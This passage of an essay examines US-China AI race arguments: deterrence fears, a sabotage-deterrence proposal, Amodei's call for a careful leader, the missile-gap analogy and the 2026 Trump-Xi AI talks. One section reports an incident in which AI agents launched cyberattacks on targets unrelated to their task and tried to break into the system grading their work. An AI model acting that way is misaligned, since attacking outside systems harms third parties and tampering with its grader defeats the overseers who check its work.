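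The most specific version of the fear concerns nuclear deterrence. Some analysts worry that superintelligence could find and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers, or produce an impenetrable missile defence. Either would eliminate the other side's second-strike capability. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and others think spies would soon copy any breakthrough. Rendall and colleagues point out that the fear could make governments quick to attack in a crisis even if it was unjustified.

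### Fear of losing control

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, after three years of training models there and at its competitor OpenAI. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces his posts accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". A senior safety researcher at Anthropic estimated a 10 per cent chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. That figure is a personal judgement, with no record of similar cases to check it against.

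In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), described an incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) launched cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that was grading their work. Amodei acknowledged that nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. He wanted every leading company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

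This is shared-catastrophe fear, because the danger does not depend on who builds the system. A Chinese company that trained its models in similar ways could have the same accident, and an American lead would not prevent it. The incident is good evidence that current AI systems can do harmful things nobody asked for, but weaker evidence about human extinction, which would take far more capable systems and the failure of whatever safeguards exist by then.

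Both fears can also serve somebody's interests, as the missile gap did. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Such actions would also help his company. Amodei writes that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of seeking regulation for its own benefit. Coxon's warning is harder to explain this way, because he gave up his job.

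### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argued against a Manhattan Project for AGI. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. They thought China would notice such a project and respond. They argued that the great powers could deter each other by threatening sabotage, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals could spy on the project, then disrupt its model training with covert cyberattacks, and bomb its data centres as a last resort.

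Their plan responds to both fears. A government might sabotage a foreign project because it expected the project to succeed, or because it expected the builders to lose control. But the threat of sabotage works only if each side's projects remain open to attack. This creates another security dilemma, because a government might put its data centres underground only to protect them from sabotage, but to its rivals it would look as if it was preparing to dominate them.

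Each government would also need to know when the other was getting close to a breakthrough. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that measurements of its abilities are often far off. A government that expected a sudden breakthrough might have to decide what to do from weak evidence, and would have a reason to attack early. Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted governments to agree on how such a conflict would escalate and to be more open about their projects. Both steps would help, but they require much of the cooperation that the threat of sabotage was supposed to replace.

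### The argument for a careful leader

In January 2026 Amodei argued that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to the news site Semafor. By September he thought AI companies were moving too fast. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
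2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that both sides comply.

Amodei (2026) kept the first half of his argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wanted the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its export controls on advanced chips. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

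Amodei believes a careful company can make its competitors more careful, because they copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. This works best when the careful company leads, but he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

The closest Cold War parallel is probably SDI, though this comparison is inferred from the two arguments, not taken from Amodei. Reagan feared a catastrophe for both superpowers and proposed a remedy the United States would build alone. Amodei also sees a danger to everyone, and wants democracies to keep their lead while they deal with it. Under both plans, the rival would have to trust the leader not to take advantage. Gorbachev did not believe Reagan's offer to share the shield, and Chinese leaders have reason for similar doubts while the United States refuses to sell their country the best chips.

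The comparison with SDI is imperfect. Amodei expects companies to publish their safety methods, which a Chinese company could use without becoming weaker, whereas SDI offered Moscow nothing similar. But SDI was a defence against weapons that already existed, while a company that stays ahead in order to be careful has to build the systems it fears.

The AI researcher Katja Grace argued against this reasoning in *Time* in May 2023. She imagined a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross by walking carefully, but one person sprints because he thinks he can sprint more carefully than his neighbour. If the ice breaks, they all fall in. Her image fits an accident better than deliberate misuse. A government that kept control of a powerful AI could use it to coerce other countries, however cautious they had been.

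Others thought Amodei was already giving up too much. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, slowed his company's development the same month and wrote, "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," which left open what pressure from China might justify.

### The missile-gap analogy

Haydn Belfield compared the AI debate with the missile gap in his 2022 essay *Are you really in a race?*, but began with an earlier case he called the "atomic gap". The physicist Leo Szilárd and many of his colleagues worked towards an American atomic bomb because they thought they were racing Hitler. This fear was reasonable in 1939, because German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom. But in June 1942 the German government decided against a large bomb programme, partly because it would take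 three or four years. The Manhattan Project carried on, even after Germany surrendered in May 1945. It had no serious rival for most of its existence, which makes it an awkward model for the commission's proposal.

Belfield worried that well-meaning experts might come to believe in an "AGI gap". If they thought an opponent had more than a 10 per cent chance of reaching AGI first, they might campaign for a national sprint. A sprint that took the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project at its peak, 0.4 per cent, would have cost about $84 billion a year. If the opponent was not sprinting, the effort would mainly bring forward a technology that nobody yet knew how to make safe.

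Belfield also found the mood of RAND in the 1950s familiar. Two of its youngest analysts had not joined its generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect the money, and he had heard people who worked on AI risk say the same about their own pensions. He wanted experts to find out whether there really was a race, to be careful when others insisted on secrecy, and not to give up their influence too easily.

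The case for an American sprint can depend on whether China is sprinting too. In an invented example, an American sprint adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe for everyone. It reduces the chance of a Chinese victory by 50 points if China is also sprinting, but does not change that chance otherwise.

| Chance that China is sprinting | Average cut in the chance of a Chinese victory | Added chance of catastrophe | The sprint is worthwhile if a Chinese victory would be at least |
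|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 points | 5 points | as bad as the catastrophe |
| 40% | 20 points | 5 points | a quarter as bad |
| 80% | 40 points | 5 points | an eighth as bad |

Nobody knows the real numbers, and the example leaves out the possibility that an American sprint would lead China to start its own. Rendall and colleagues are especially worried about this. They compare AI with past arms races in general and warn of three dangers: the rival might win, the race might cause a war, and humans might lose control of AI. They write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", and want the United States to avoid provoking it.

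Belfield mostly chose cases in which the fear was mistaken, so his cases cannot show how often such fears are right. He acknowledged that governments also make the opposite mistake, as when Americans expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb. Spending on AI has grown without a government sprint. In 2025 a handful of American technology companies spent several times $84 billion on data centres and other capital projects. They were competing with each other as well as with China, so proof that China was not racing might not slow them much.

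### How close China is

One reply to the analogy is that China's AI ability is now easy to see. In 1960 Americans argued about missiles that nobody had found, but Chinese companies release AI models that anyone can download and test. Early in 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

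Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, gave a very different estimate for chips in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought China was "probably many years behind" in building its own, and said it had ordered few of the best chips that the American company Nvidia is allowed to sell there. The two estimates measure different things, and a country can be close behind in today's models but lack the computing power to keep up with later ones. Bessent also had an interest in showing that the export controls were working.

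This reply refutes the simplest form of the analogy, in which the rival barely exists, but it does not answer Belfield's question. A released model shows what a Chinese company was able to build, but not whether the country's leaders have ordered a sprint to superintelligence. A seven-month lag would fit either a country trying to overtake the United States or one content to follow it cheaply. Companies can also withhold their best models, so the released ones show only the minimum that China can do.

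### Whether China would keep an agreement

A second reply is that Beijing might use an agreement to hold back the United States while China caught up. One of Belfield's examples supports this worry. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly because it assumed the Americans would cheat, although Richard Nixon had closed the American programme. Belfield counts this as another mistaken race, but it also meant that the United States kept to a treaty without inspections while the Soviet Union broke it.

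The recent evidence about China comes from trade. According to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), China was on course to buy the soybeans it had promised for 2026 but had delivered only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, said his country had learned to fulfil its promises "step by step", which lets it hold something back if Washington becomes tougher. This shows that Beijing bargains hard over public promises, but it is only weak evidence about whether China would secretly break a limit on AI.

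China might also refuse to sign. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. In the 1960s, the Soviet Union similarly refused to negotiate before it reached parity. If Salib is right, Amodei's third step will be difficult, because export controls are meant to keep China behind. They could still help in bargaining, but only if an American government was willing to relax them in return.

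### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader, met in Washington in September 2026. They agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which would next meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both governments announced it and promised faster work on communications for military crises (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Xi said at the summit that AI should always be "under human control".

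Some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline. Like the hotline, it is easy to accept because neither side has to give up any weapon or research. But the two leaders could use the hotline for any message, whereas it is unclear which AI incidents call for a warning. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A government may also hesitate to use it, because reporting that one of its country's models had got out of control would reveal to the other side how capable that model was. Since companies run most of the models, a government can pass on a warning only if the company has told it what happened.

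On 10 November Bessent described what he expected from the next summit, in the Chinese city of Shenzhen. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the two countries expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Safety testing is a good subject for a first agreement because better tests in one country do not endanger the other, though the tests may reveal something about what a country's models can do.

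Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent announced their main result on AI the next day. He said in one sentence that they had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, and in another that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first wording would cover the choice of every target, while the second might cover only the decision to begin a campaign. Xi had already agreed with Joe Biden in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new agreement goes further on either reading. But an officer who approves a computer's recommendation in two seconds is also "involved", and an outsider could hardly check how long the officer took. Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the agreement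 would work.

Neither government announced much else about AI from the summit. According to the AsiaOne report, the Chinese account of the meeting lacked details or a timetable. The report mentions neither a formal session of the dialogue nor an agreement on testing. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi again urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026) reports that Trump, in his own speech, called AI "almost completely good" and promised to block any "globalist regulation" of it.

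Rivalry continued alongside the talks. A new American rule further restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day the leaders met. Bessent said that competition would not affect the military agreement, and that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, had told ABC News after the first summit that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI for competition, which made it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

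### The four questions applied to AI

The questions that separated the Cold War episodes can also be put to these arguments.

| Argument | What do people fear? | What would reduce the fear? | Could evidence about the rival dispel it? | Would the remedy make the rival less safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A national sprint to AGI | China gets there first | a secure American lead, or proof that China is not sprinting | yes, in principle | probably, if the lead threatened China's nuclear deterrent |
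| A slowdown by everyone | any builder loses control | more time and better safety methods | no | no |
| Threatened sabotage | a rival's success or its accident | a clear view of each other's largest projects | partly | yes, because its data centres become targets |
| A careful leader | both a Chinese lead and an accident | a lead combined with reliable safety methods | only the fear of China | the lead might; published safety methods would not |
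| An incident channel | an accident that spreads or looks like an attack | quick and truthful warnings | partly; an explanation could show that an incident was not an attack | no |

The third question helps tell the arguments apart. If good evidence showed that China was not sprinting, someone who supported an American sprint only out of fear of China should change his mind. Amodei would have less reason to insist on a lead, but his case for slowing down would be as strong as before.

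The answers in the last column are the least certain, because historians have nothing for China like the Soviet records and interviews that became available after 1991. Xi's public calls for human control are consistent with both a real fear of an accident and a wish to slow the country that is ahead.
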